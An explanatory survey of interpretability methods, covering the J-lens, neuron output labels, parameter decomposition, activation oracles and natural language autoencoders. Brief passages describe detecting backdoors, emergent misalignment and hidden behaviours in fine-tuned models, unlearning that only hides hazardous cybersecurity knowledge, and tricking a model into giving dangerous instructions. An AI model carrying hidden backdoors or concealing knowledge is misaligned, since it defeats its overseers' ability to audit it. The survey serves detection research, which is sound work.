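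Gurnee and colleagues average over many prompts to separate a direction's general tendency from its use in a particular context. But averaging can hide opposing effects. If a direction raised the score of "river" in half of all contexts and lowered it equally in the other half, the effects would cancel and "river" would be missing from the list. Because derivatives describe small changes, the list may also poorly predict the effect of a large change along the direction.

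Neuronpedia's *Jacobian lens* page lets visitors try the method on open models. When a Qwen model there handles the web-spinning question, "spiders" tops the list of words, even though the model writes out no reasoning. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the J-lens words included "halfway" and "done", neither of which was in the prompt or the output. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* argues that such intermediate results should be expected, because layers can pass them on only through the residual stream. The word lists do not show how the layers computed these results.

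The J-lens only partly solves the problem of early layers, since its lists are still noisy in roughly the first third of the model. In its basic form, it can also name only concepts that correspond to a single token. Neel Nanda reproduced some of the findings on an open-weight model in a commentary. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports an unsuccessful attempt on GPT-2, a much older and smaller model.

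### When input and output labels disagree

In the first of their two posts, Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens to interpret the vectors that neurons add. They wanted to re-examine three reasons for giving up on interpreting neurons: neurons activate on unrelated inputs, the representation of a concept changes between layers, and facts are spread over many neurons. On the first reason, they found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

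The 1% figure counts only neurons that contribute more than one concept at once. A neuron whose outgoing vector has one clear meaning can activate on any number of unrelated inputs and still contribute one concept each time, so the figure doesn't refute the 2023 finding that most neurons had no recognisable trigger. The figure may also be too low, since a second concept with no single-token name could be missing from the J-lens list.

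Anyone searching a catalogue of input labels for "John" would miss neuron 2760, which makes that name more likely for both the password cracker and the Gospel author. The neuron's output can also be misread. Its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it adds its outgoing vector with the sign reversed. A researcher who applied the lens to the vector as stored in the weights would find "John" among the words the neuron appears to make less likely.

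In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025), Gur-Arieh and colleagues described features using both the inputs that activate them and their effects on the output. To find a feature's effects, they either applied the unembedding matrix directly to its vector or amplified the feature while the model processed text and recorded which tokens' scores rose most. A language model then turned the lists of tokens into descriptions. Combining this output evidence with activating inputs gave the best results on tests of both what triggers a feature and what effect it has.

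Output evidence can help predict what activates a unit because a unit is often active just before the words it promotes, as with the "Titanic" neuron and "boat". Gur-Arieh and colleagues even used output-based descriptions to find inputs that activated some features thought to be "dead" because earlier searches had never found them active. A method that needs activating examples cannot describe such features.

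### Neuron outputs across layers, and facts

If the meaning of a direction changed completely from one layer to the next, a neuron's output label would tell us little about neurons in other layers. Shone and Dunlap tested this by moving neurons' outputs to other layers, and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of them. This is in some tension with the J-lens, which is designed to correct for changes between layers. Both can be right, because whatever an early neuron adds stays in the residual stream until something removes it, so later layers have to work with vectors written at many depths. The finding is also approximate and doesn't hold for every layer, so it is compatible with the logit lens doing badly in early layers.

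Their third result is that making a model recall a fact incorrectly usually required changing many neurons, which agrees with the older view that facts are distributed. However, these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, and Shone and Dunlap conclude that the model reaches the answer by several interpretable paths. This suggests that labels for individual neurons can be useful, even though a fact usually can't be read from one neuron alone.

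### Testing an output label by ablation and steering

If neuron 2760 adds "John", ablating it where it is active should make "John" less likely, and adding its reversed vector to other activations should make "John" more likely. A random vector of the same length should not have the same effect. Without this comparison, a researcher might mistake the disturbance that any large change causes for the neuron's own effect.

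An ablation that changes nothing is not enough to reject the label, because other neurons may provide the same information. Intervening on several neurons together can address this redundancy. Arora and colleagues, for example, changed a model's answers by steering small sets of neurons. The choice of token also matters. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, so ablating a neuron where its activation is between those extremes tests very little.

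A successful intervention supports the label but does not show that it is complete. In the toy network, (0, 1, 0) raises the score of "river" by 2, (0, 0, −1) raises it by 1, and the neuron's own (0, 1, −2) raises it by 4. The label "promotes 'river'" is true of all three quite different vectors. Ablation and steering would both confirm it, but a researcher who measured only the probability of "river" would not learn that the neuron also silences a later neuron.

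This seems to matter in real models too. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner describe features that have similar top output words, though only one of them steers the model's answer. They report that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether it will steer behaviour. These preliminary results suggest that a list of the words a unit promotes leaves out information needed to predict even the unit's effect on the answer.

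Gurnee and colleagues use a narrower intervention than adding a whole vector. They measure how strongly an activation points along the J-lens directions for two words, swap the two strengths, and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. For the web-spinning question, one could swap "spider" and "ant" and check whether the answer changes from eight to six. That change would be much stronger evidence than making the model say "spider", because the model would have to use the swapped concept in the next step of its reasoning.

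Suppressing the part of the activations that a few J-lens directions can reproduce left the model able to write fluently and make many automatic inferences, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. So the J-lens picks out something the model uses, but much of what the network does lies outside it, and even a complete and correct list of J-lens words would only partly describe the activation.

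### Comparisons with trained tools

Another test of labels is whether they help someone choose the right neuron for a practical job. In their second post, Shone and Dunlap had a Claude agent or a simple similarity search choose neurons based on each one's most activating passages, automated description and J-lens words. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons' outputs, used as steering vectors, worked about as well as trained methods.

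The steering result is the more impressive of the two because the neurons needed no extra training or labelled data. We would also expect this result if output labels are mostly right about what neurons add. Detection depends on what activates a neuron, and a single neuron may respond to only some kinds of harmful text, whereas a trained classifier can combine many signals. Because the selection used both input and output evidence, the comparison doesn't show how much the J-lens contributed.

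Shone and Dunlap then compared each neuron in several fine-tuned models with the same neuron in the original model. Some had backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. Others showed emergent misalignment, where training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly more generally. Still others showed subliminal learning, where a model picks up another model's traits from seemingly unrelated data. Fine-tuning appeared to reuse the neurons' existing functions, which would explain why labels from the original model remained useful. The neurons also helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours.

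The last case study dealt with unlearning, which is further training meant to make a model forget something. Shone and Dunlap examined public models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity material. Most of the methods seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Either would lower a model's accuracy on questions about the material, so accuracy scores could not distinguish them, but examining the neurons helped to do so. Where the effect of the training generalised, it appeared to work much like a backdoor.

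### Steering as a way to label visual features

Steering can produce a label as well as test one. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026), Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues did this with vision-language models, in which an image encoder passes its vectors to a language model. They gave the encoder a blank white image, added one SAE feature's vector at every position in a middle layer, and asked the language model what it saw. Its answer became the feature's description. The method needs no example images and takes only one pass through the encoder per feature.

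The researchers scored each description by having an image generator make pictures from it and calculating how often such a picture activated the feature more strongly than a randomly chosen image did. Chance is 50%. For Gemma 3, steering descriptions reached 67.5%. Descriptions written from the five most activating images, with heatmaps marking the active regions, reached 79.1%, and steering the encoder while it processed those five images raised this to 83.8%. Steering with random vectors of the same length scored much lower than steering with real features, so the steering descriptions depend on the feature. A larger language model also improved them.

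A blank image helps because it has no background to confuse with the feature. For one feature, the top images led to the label "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", while steering led to a description of thin, intertwining branches with berries. Ferrando and colleagues looked at the 300 features in each model on which the two methods' scores differed most. In Gemma 3, the top-image method with heatmaps mislabeled a background feature as an animal 125 times, and steering never did. These were the most extreme disagreements, so the error is presumably less common among features in general.

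Combining the methods did little to fix this. The combination that scored 83.8% still made the animal mistake 116 times. Hiding the inactive parts of the images, instead of marking the active parts with a heatmap, reduced the mistakes to 12 but lowered the score to 78.8%. The score probably doesn't reflect the error because a generated picture of a bird on a branch also contains a branch, which is enough to activate a branch feature.

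## Descriptions of the weights, part by part

A list of the words that a unit promotes leaves out how the unit works with others to produce an answer. The weights also contain this information, because together with the network's design they determine what the network does with every input, but it is hard to read. Researchers have come close to reading it in small networks trained on arithmetic, and they are now trying to do the same with language models by splitting the weights into simple parts and describing each one.

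### A network that adds on a circle

Modular addition is addition that wraps around, like the hours on a clock, so 9 + 5 is 2 modulo 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon memorised these pairs, but it took about 10,000 passes through them to get nearly all the other pairs right, a delayed jump in accuracy that researchers call grokking.

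The network's embedding matrix holds a vector of 128 numbers for each input from 0 to 112. For each of the 128 positions, Nanda and colleagues took the values across all 113 inputs and applied a Fourier transform, which rewrites a sequence of values as a sum of sine and cosine waves. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had a noticeable size, and the later parts of the network used five of those.

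A sine and a cosine of the same frequency place each number on a circle. At frequency k, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, and full turns drop out, just as multiples of 113 do. The attention and MLP layers compute the sine and cosine of the combined angle from products of the separate ones, for example

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb).

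The output weights then give each candidate answer c a score that is roughly a weighted sum, over the five frequencies, of

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113).

Every cosine equals 1 at the right answer. At a wrong answer, some are high and others low, so they partly cancel. A smaller case shows this. Take 3 + 6 modulo 7, where the answer is 2, and use two equally weighted frequencies:

| Candidate answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
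|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine for k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Cosine for k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

The right answer leads by 0.38 with the first frequency alone and by 1.60 with both. Modulo 113, a single frequency would leave almost no lead, since the right answer would score 1 and the best wrong answer 0.998.

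This formula has passed unusually demanding tests for a description of a network. It explains 95% of the variance in the network's scores (guessing the average score would explain none). When Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's scores with the formula's, the loss on new pairs fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

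*Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports the same multiplication method in recurrent networks, which read their inputs one at a time. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains why each neuron settles on a single frequency: the random starting weights determine which one.

### Other algorithms for the same sums

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that similar networks, trained to add modulo 59, can use a different algorithm. They call the one above the Clock. In their alternative, the Pizza, the network averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the line identifies the answer. The score for c becomes

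|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor is close to zero when the two numbers lie almost opposite each other on a circle, because their midpoint is near the centre, where all the lines meet. A Pizza network therefore needs several circles, so that others work for the pairs where one fails. The network that Zhong and colleagues studied got 32.8% of pairs right with one circle and 91.4% with three.

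With a single circle isolated, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in this network's scores, but the Clock formula still explained 75%. A researcher who had tried only the Clock might have accepted it. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) shows the same problem with artificial scores, where each formula explains 81% of the variance in scores generated from the other. The formulas can be distinguished only where their predictions differ, so Zhong and colleagues measured whether the right answer's score depends on the distance between the two inputs, as it should only under the Pizza formula.

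Two later papers question this distinction. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) examines hundreds of networks and a Clock and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues released. In the first hidden layer, both released networks arrange the inputs in the same flat disc, the shape expected of a Pizza network. The paper concludes that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes the Clock and the Pizza as versions of one more abstract algorithm. In this algorithm, each frequency narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and the right answer is the one that all the groups share. The number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

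In contrast, *Grokking Can Be Steered* finds that in networks that add modulo 31, the right answer's score barely depends on the distance between the inputs, which fits the Clock better than the Pizza. The two results may be compatible, because this one concerns the final scores and the other concerns a hidden layer. But after three years of work on one of the simplest tasks available, researchers still disagree about what to call the algorithm, though they agree about the frequencies.

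### Splitting a weight matrix

The Fourier transform worked because researchers knew the task, and arithmetic on a circle has a natural set of waves. Nobody knows of an equivalent for language. Parameter decomposition instead trains a set of simple parts that add up to each weight matrix:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each term is a rank-one matrix, which takes the dot product of the input with a read direction v and outputs a write direction u multiplied by the result.

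A matrix has infinitely many such splits. For example, the two-by-two matrix that leaves every input unchanged can be split into a part that copies the first number and a part that copies the second. It can also be split into a part that reads and writes along (1, 1) and a part that does so along (1, −1). If the network only ever produces inputs like (3, 3) and (2, −2), every input needs both parts of the first split but only one part of the second, so the second split is a better guide to how the network uses the matrix.

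The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes three versions of the method. Attribution-based parameter decomposition estimated how much each part contributed to an output. Stochastic parameter decomposition instead partially removed rank-one parts at random, which needed less computation and made the method less sensitive to its settings. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, then introduced adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD, and applied it to a complete language model.

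VPD trains the parts to have four properties:

- They add up to the original weights. A leftover term makes up any difference, and training keeps it small.
- As few of them as possible matter for any one input.
- The parts that don't matter for an input can be removed in any combination, wholly or partly, without changing the output.
- Each part is simple. Every part is rank-one, and a penalty on parts that matter often encourages the method to separate a part with two unrelated jobs into two.

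To decide which parts matter, a second network examines the model's activations and gives every part, at every token, a causal importance g between 0 and 1. The part then runs at strength

m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r can be anything from 0 to 1. A part with g = 1 always runs at full strength. A part with g = 0 may run at any strength, including zero, and the output should stay the same. Training penalises high values of g as well as changes in the output, so a part gets a high g only if removing it does damage.

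The words "in any combination" rule out a kind of cheating. Someone could invent a separate part for each training text, built to reproduce the model's output on that text alone, and mark only that part as important. Removing all the other parts at once would leave the output perfect, but the parts would reveal nothing about how the model works. Removing only some of the others would spoil the output and reveal the cheating.

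There are far too many combinations to test them all, and random tests can miss the worst ones. Suppose 100 supposedly unimportant parts each change a word's score by 0.1, half of them upwards and half downwards. Removing them all leaves the score unchanged, and running them at random strengths typically changes it by about 0.3. Removing only the 50 that lower the score raises it by 5. VPD searches for such combinations by adjusting r step by step to make the output as wrong as possible. Bushnaq and colleagues found that without this search, training produced decompositions that a well-chosen removal could break completely.

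The same example shows how the test can be too strict. If the 100 effects are noise from unused parts, the harmful combination would not come up in practice. When evaluating a decomposition, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the search use one combination for a whole batch of texts, so that it has to find systematic faults. They have not settled how much robustness is enough.

### What the parts of a small language model respond to

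Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer model with 67 million parameters and split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 parts. The method used only about 10,000 of these, and processing a token required 205 on average. Doubling or quadrupling the number of available parts hardly changed how many the method used, which suggests that this number depends more on the model than on the researcher's settings. By contrast, transcoders, which imitate MLP layers, tended to use almost every feature they had, splitting broad ones into narrower ones.

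The model's loss was 2.71. It was 2.72 with all the parts at full strength, and between 2.94 and 3.02 with only the important ones, depending on the cut-off. The original model had already reached this last level after about a tenth of its training. The parts also failed under a determined search, in which the divergence between the altered and original outputs was 0.83 after 20 steps and 40.2 after 320. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* therefore describes the any-combination requirement as only partly satisfied.

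To label each part, the researchers gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro activating examples, up to 30 passages in which the part was important, along with the part's location and the tokens that most often occurred with it or followed it. They asked for a label of eight words. One part of an attention matrix responds to "it", another to newlines, and another to conjunctions such as "and" and "but". The weights determine the parts, but most of the evidence for the labels comes from text, so they can be wrong in the same ways as other labels based on activating examples. For example, Bushnaq and colleagues noticed that the labels for two parts didn't mention that the parts tend to respond just after the first token of a text.

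The researchers compared the parts with transcoder features using intruder detection. A judge model sees several passages that activate a unit and one that doesn't, and has to find the odd one out. Random guessing would be correct 20% of the time. When the researchers ignored importances below 0.1, the parts scored about as well as features from ordinary transcoders, and better than features from transcoders trained, like VPD, on the model's final output. The judge never sees the unit's description, so the test measures whether the passages have something in common, and a part with a wrong description could still score well.

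### A pronoun, a bracket and an emoticon

Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with probability 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the smallest set of parts that preserves this prediction, and drew the connections between them. When they required only that the chosen parts work on their own, six were enough. Some take the information that the subject is female from "princess" and carry it forward, and others respond to the verb "lost" and make a pronoun more likely. These six parts alone give "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than the full model, and they also work for "The lady lost".

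This explanation is wrong about the rest of the model. If the other parts didn't matter, removing some of them would make no difference, but a well-chosen partial removal cut the probability of "her" to less than 0.0005. Requiring the set to work despite such removals increased it to 150 parts, which kept the probability at 0.443. Many of the additional parts presumably lower the probability of other words. Bushnaq and colleagues don't try to explain all 150, and a person would struggle to follow them even with a correct label on each.

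The corresponding set for "The prince lost" has 160 parts. It shares 95 with the princess set, but not those that carry femaleness. When the researchers ran the princess sentence with the six main parts from the prince sentence, the model predicted "his". This suggests that the model uses "his" unless something indicates a woman.

The second case was closing a bracket. After "< u , v" the model gives ">" a probability of 0.547. This falls to 0.158 without one MLP part, 0.243 without another, and 0.046 without both. The model then favours other closing symbols, so these two parts seem to determine which kind of bracket to close, while other parts register that something is open. Attention in the third layer also uses what attention in the second layer has brought forward, so the layers work partly in sequence. A 14-part version of this circuit again looked convincing but failed the adversarial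 test.

Finally, Bushnaq and colleagues edited the model by hand. They picked a part that is active on the first character of emoticons such as ":)" and replaced its write direction with one that promotes the letter "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. They compared the edit with LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights trained to produce the same change. Adapters trained on ten examples disturbed nearby text less than the hand edit, but did not do better on text in general. With 947 examples, they did better on both. The edit shows that the researchers understood this part well enough to repurpose it. It is weaker evidence about the other parts, since they say they chose the task because a few parts seemed to deal only with emoticons.

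### Larger models, with fewer guarantees

VPD takes a lot of compute. The training settings that Bushnaq and colleagues report imply that the decomposition processed about 13 billion tokens, a quarter of what the model was trained on. Each step needed several passes through the model, and the network that estimates causal importance is wider than the model it examines. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) reduces the compute needed by looking only for the parts that process a chosen set of texts.

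Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, take a different approach. Their method, ASPD, pairs every part with a feature of the activations, much like an SAE feature. If the feature is active at a token, its part is switched on. Training asks the active parts to reproduce the output of the matrix they belong to, instead of the output of the whole model many layers later. This made the method practical on single matrices from much larger models. Its intruder detection scores, with chance again at 0.20, were well above those of VPD:

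| Model | ASPD | VPD |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.57 | 0.22 |

Bushnaq and colleagues warn that VPD usually needs retuning for each new model, so its results may partly reflect its settings. A transcoder reinterpreted as a set of weight parts also scored 0.60 on Qwen3-8B, so ASPD had no advantage over an existing tool on this test.

Its advantage was clearer when Cao and colleagues edited the weights. They used a separately trained SAE to pick a feature of the matrix's output, then deleted the parts that affected that feature most. On Qwen3-8B, the effects of these deletions were 6.7 times as concentrated on the chosen feature as the effects of deleting random parts. The figure was 2.5 for the transcoder and 0.9 for VPD.

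They also split all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 parts and found some that correspond to steps in a known circuit for choosing which of two names comes next. Some parts were coarser than expected, such as one for "a token after a name" where they had hoped for "a token after John". Another part reads features for news organisations such as NBC and Fox and passes its result to a part whose output relates to news more generally.

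ASPD gives up two of VPD's requirements to achieve this. Its parts don't have to add up to the original weights or be removable in any combination. Cao and colleagues tested both requirements and left them out because the effects were mixed or harmful. But the any-combination requirement showed that the six-part account of "her" was incomplete. Without it, a set of parts may be easier to label and edit while leaving out more of what the model does.

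### Labels without activating examples

WeightLens, which Golimblevskaia and colleagues developed alongside CircuitLens, also gets its words from the weights. It works on transcoder features, each of which has a read direction and a write direction. It first takes the dot product of the read direction with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary, and keeps the tokens whose scores stand out by at least 4 or 4.5 standard deviations, depending on the model. It then looks for features in earlier layers whose write directions match the read direction unusually well, and adds the tokens from their labels to the list. Finally, it runs each candidate token through the model and discards any that don't activate the feature.

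The method merges different forms of a word, so if "river", "rivers" and "stream" survived, the label would be "river, stream". It can also add the words that the feature promotes, though it cannot check these. The method doesn't need a language model to write the description. It also doesn't need a collection of text at this stage, although training the transcoder required one.

Golimblevskaia and colleagues tested about 250 features per layer. A language model was generally better at writing new text that activated a feature when given its WeightLens label than when given a label drawn from activating examples. The WeightLens labels did worse when the test was whether the feature stayed inactive on unrelated text, probably because many features also depend on context that a list of tokens can't capture. Combining WeightLens with CircuitLens made the labels less dependent on the choice of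 text.

WeightLens found a validated label for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma 2 2B and 25.4% in Llama 3.2 1B. In the two newer models, the share was lowest in the middle layers, where most features respond to particular contexts instead of particular tokens. The features that WeightLens could not label also tended to get poor labels when labeled from activating examples.

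## Models trained to describe activations

The labels discussed so far describe units that a network uses on many inputs. Researchers often want to know what a single activation contains, at one token of one conversation. An SAE produces a list of active features and the J-lens produces a list of words, but someone still has to interpret either list. A more direct approach is to give the activation to a language model and ask what is in it.

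A language model can describe activations because its layers process vectors, not words. A researcher can run the model on a prompt such as "Tell me facts about X" and replace the vector at the position of X with an activation from a different run. The rest of the model processes the inserted activation as if it stood for a word, and the text the model then writes serves as the description.

*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) used models with no special training to describe activations. When the activations came from the last token of "Alexander the Great" at successive layers, the descriptions first concerned Great Britain, then the Great Depression, and finally Alexander. SelfIE (Chen and colleagues, 2024) works in a similar way. But an ordinary model isn't trained to read another layer's activation in place of a word, so *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt,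 2024) trained a model on activations paired with questions and correct answers. The answers were available because the activations came from conversations in which a model had instructions to behave in a certain way, such as talking like a pirate.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues point out that in every method of this kind, the layers after the transplant can add information that the activation didn't contain. If the activation stands for France and the prompt asks for the capital of X, the answer "Paris" may come entirely from those later layers.

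### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, wanted a model that could answer questions very unlike the ones in its training. Their activation oracle starts as a copy of the target model, the one whose activations it will read, and gets a LoRA adapter. Its prompt states which layer the activations came from, followed by one question mark per activation and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" Early in the oracle's processing, the researchers add each activation v to the vector h at its question mark, after scaling it to the same length as h:

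h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖,

where ‖h‖ is the length of h. If h is (3, 4), its length is 5. An activation of (0, 20) then becomes (0, 5), and the sum is (3, 9). The scaling lets the oracle accept vectors of very different sizes, but it also means that the oracle learns nothing about how long the original activation was. Pan and colleagues had replaced the vector outright. When Karvonen and colleagues tried this at their preferred layer, the vectors grew 100,000-fold during training.

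The training mixture had a million examples of three kinds:

| Task | Examples | What the oracle has to do | Source of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context prediction | 600,000 | Predict the tokens just before or after the activation | The text itself |
| Classification | 336,000 | Answer a yes/no question, such as whether a statement is true | Seven existing labelled datasets |
| System-prompt questions | 64,000 | Answer questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?" | The hidden instructions in Pan and colleagues' data |

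Context prediction needs no labels, so any large body of text can supply examples.

Training on the full mixture of three tasks gave better results than training on parts of it in ten of twelve combinations of model and test, and the differences in the other two were within the margin of error. In one test, the researchers fine-tuned models on biographies of 100 invented people, gave a model only a person's name, and asked the oracle about details such as the person's favourite food. For the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% without oracle training to about 14% with the full mixture. Accuracy reached 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5, but the additional tasks made no clear difference for that model.

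Adding a task also adds examples, so the researchers compared training mixtures of equal size on Qwen3-8B. With 400,000 examples each, a mixture that included context prediction did better on most measures than one without it. Training on the full million examples worked better still, so variety and quantity both seem to help. Varied data also made the choice of training settings matter less. On one test, an oracle trained only on the system-prompt questions scored 91% with the best learning rate and 65% with the second best, while the full mixture gave fairly stable results. On four tests with models that had secrets or hidden behaviours, the best oracles matched or beat earlier methods that use the model's internals.

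### Why oracles are hard to use

An oracle's answers depend on how the researcher words the question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simple rewordings moved test scores by about 10% in either direction. They compare, for example, "Why did the assistant answer with this?" with "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?" The second question suggests an answer, so an oracle could answer yes because of the question instead of the activation.

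Oracles also confidently make things up. When the researchers asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle gave the unrelated answer that users choose the name "C4YOURSELF" because it is memorable. Training these oracles to answer questions from a single narrow dataset probably made both problems worse. But Karvonen and colleagues report that their more broadly trained oracles often guess wrong too. This broader training doesn't teach an oracle to express uncertainty, so it usually gives an answer whether or not the activation supports one.

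*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports tests of the publicly released oracles for Qwen3 models on unfamiliar tasks. Many answers were too vague to falsify. For example, "The model is reconsidering its approach" would fit almost any long piece of reasoning. When pressed for specifics, the oracles made things up. Even correct answers were hard to interpret. Most training examples involve predicting nearby text, so an oracle can recover the words around an activation and paraphrase them, a shortcut called text inversion. An oracle is also a capable language model, so it can sometimes answer from its own general knowledge.

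An oracle may also make inferences that the target model never made. Anthropic's introduction to activation oracles gives the example of a model whose activations encode several facts about a user but not the conclusion that the user is Irish. An oracle could infer this from those facts and report that the model represents the user as Irish, which would be wrong about the model even if the user is Irish.

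*Building Better Activation Oracles* tries to fix these problems by changing the training data. It proposes two rules for choosing examples. The activation should plausibly contain the answer, which is more likely when the target model wrote the text itself. And the oracle should not be able to answer the question just by recovering the surrounding text. Following these rules reduced both invention and vagueness by a modest but significant amount. The rules make sense, because training on questions whose answers aren't in the activation teaches the oracle to guess. But the oracle still has general knowledge and can still reason beyond what it reads from the activation. The paper also introduces AObench, a set of tests for comparing oracles.

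### Predictive Concept Decoders

*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) restricts what the answering model receives about the activation. An encoder compares the activation at each token with a dictionary of 32,768 directions, called concepts, and keeps only the 16 strongest matches. The decoder, a copy of the target model with a LoRA adapter, receives only those matches and the question. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it can't select concepts to suit a particular answer. A researcher who doubts an answer can look up the labels of the concepts the decoder received.

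The researchers trained the encoder and decoder on web text divided into stretches of 16 tokens. The target model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, processed two consecutive stretches. The encoder compressed the activations from the second, and the decoder used the result to predict the third. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained the decoder to answer questions about what the target model assumes about its user, such as whether the user is married.

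The bottleneck did little harm on this task. Once the first stage had used at least 36 million tokens, the system answered questions about two attributes it had not practised, gender and age, about as well as a LatentQA decoder that received the whole activations. Using an SAE as the encoder worked poorly, so it seems important to train the encoder and decoder together. The bottleneck did more harm when the researchers tricked the target model into giving dangerous instructions and asked the decoder what the model was thinking about. For one of the three tricks, removing the bottleneck more than tripled how often the decoder detected the danger. The concepts' interpretability scores levelled off after around 100 million training tokens, and SAEs with 50 active features per token overtook them.

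Two case studies use the concepts to check an answer. In the first, the target model refused 50 harmful requests, usually citing the user's safety. When asked whether the assistant was more concerned about the user or itself, the decoder gave legal liability as the reason about half the time. In 48 of the 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a label that included "mentions of legal or formal contexts". Huang and colleagues treat this as independent support for the decoder's answer, but the label also covers full stops and references to future events, so the concept may have been active for one of those reasons. Comparing its activity on harmful and harmless requests would be a useful check.

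The second case is more convincing because an experiment on the network supports the decoder's answer. The target model often ranks 9.11 above 9.9. When the researchers asked the decoder which non-numerical concepts the model was considering, it mentioned times and dates about 30% of the time, and concepts related to dates were among the most active in over 90% of cases. Read as dates, 9.11 (9 November) comes after 9.9 (9 September). Earlier work by Meng and colleagues had found that suppressing neurons related to dates corrects the error.

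### The natural language autoencoder

LatentQA and activation oracles learn from examples with known answers or from predicting text. For most activations, nobody knows a complete and correct description. The natural language autoencoder (NLA) of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoids this problem by scoring a description on whether a second model can recreate the activation from it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter introduction to the method, describes this as a round trip from activation to text and back.

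The first half, the verbalizer, is a copy of the target model. Its prompt is a request to describe a vector, with a special token where the vector goes. The researchers scale the activation to a suitable length and substitute it for that token's vector. The verbalizer then writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. It receives only this one activation, without a question or any of the original conversation.

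The second half, the reconstructor, is also a copy of the target model, but it stops at the layer the activation came from. If the activation came from layer 20, the reconstructor keeps only the first 20 layers. It reads the description, and a learned matrix and a fixed vector turn its activation at the last token into a guess at the original one. Call the original activation h and the guess ĥ. The loss is the average squared distance between them:

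L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖².

This number is hard to interpret by itself, so the researchers compare it with the loss from always guessing the average activation h̄. The result is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²).

Suppose there are only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), which is a squared distance of 0.5 from each. If the reconstructor guesses (0.8, 0.2) for the first and (0.4, 0.8) for the second, the squared errors are 0.08 and 0.20. The loss is their average, 0.14, so

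FVE = 1 − 0.14 / 0.5 = 0.72.

Perfect guesses would give 1. Guessing (0.5, 0.5) both times would give 0, even though this guess is not far from either activation. A reconstructor that reproduces only what all activations have in common therefore scores 0.

### The warm start

The verbalizer and reconstructor can't start as plain copies of the model and learn from the loss alone. An untrained verbalizer has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word, so it writes nonsense, and the reconstructor can't learn anything useful from it. In some early runs, the text degenerated into gibberish while the fraction of variance explained (FVE) went up, which was possible because the loss doesn't require the text to be readable.

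Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with ordinary supervised training. They cut passages off at random points and record the target model's activation at the last token of each. Claude Opus 4.5 reads each shortened passage and lists the features that a language model would probably use to predict what comes next. For a passage on Korean history that breaks off at "the Annals of the Jos", its list included the need to complete "Joseon Dynasty". The verbalizer learns to produce these lists from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the lists. After this training, the FVE is typically 0.3 to 0.4.

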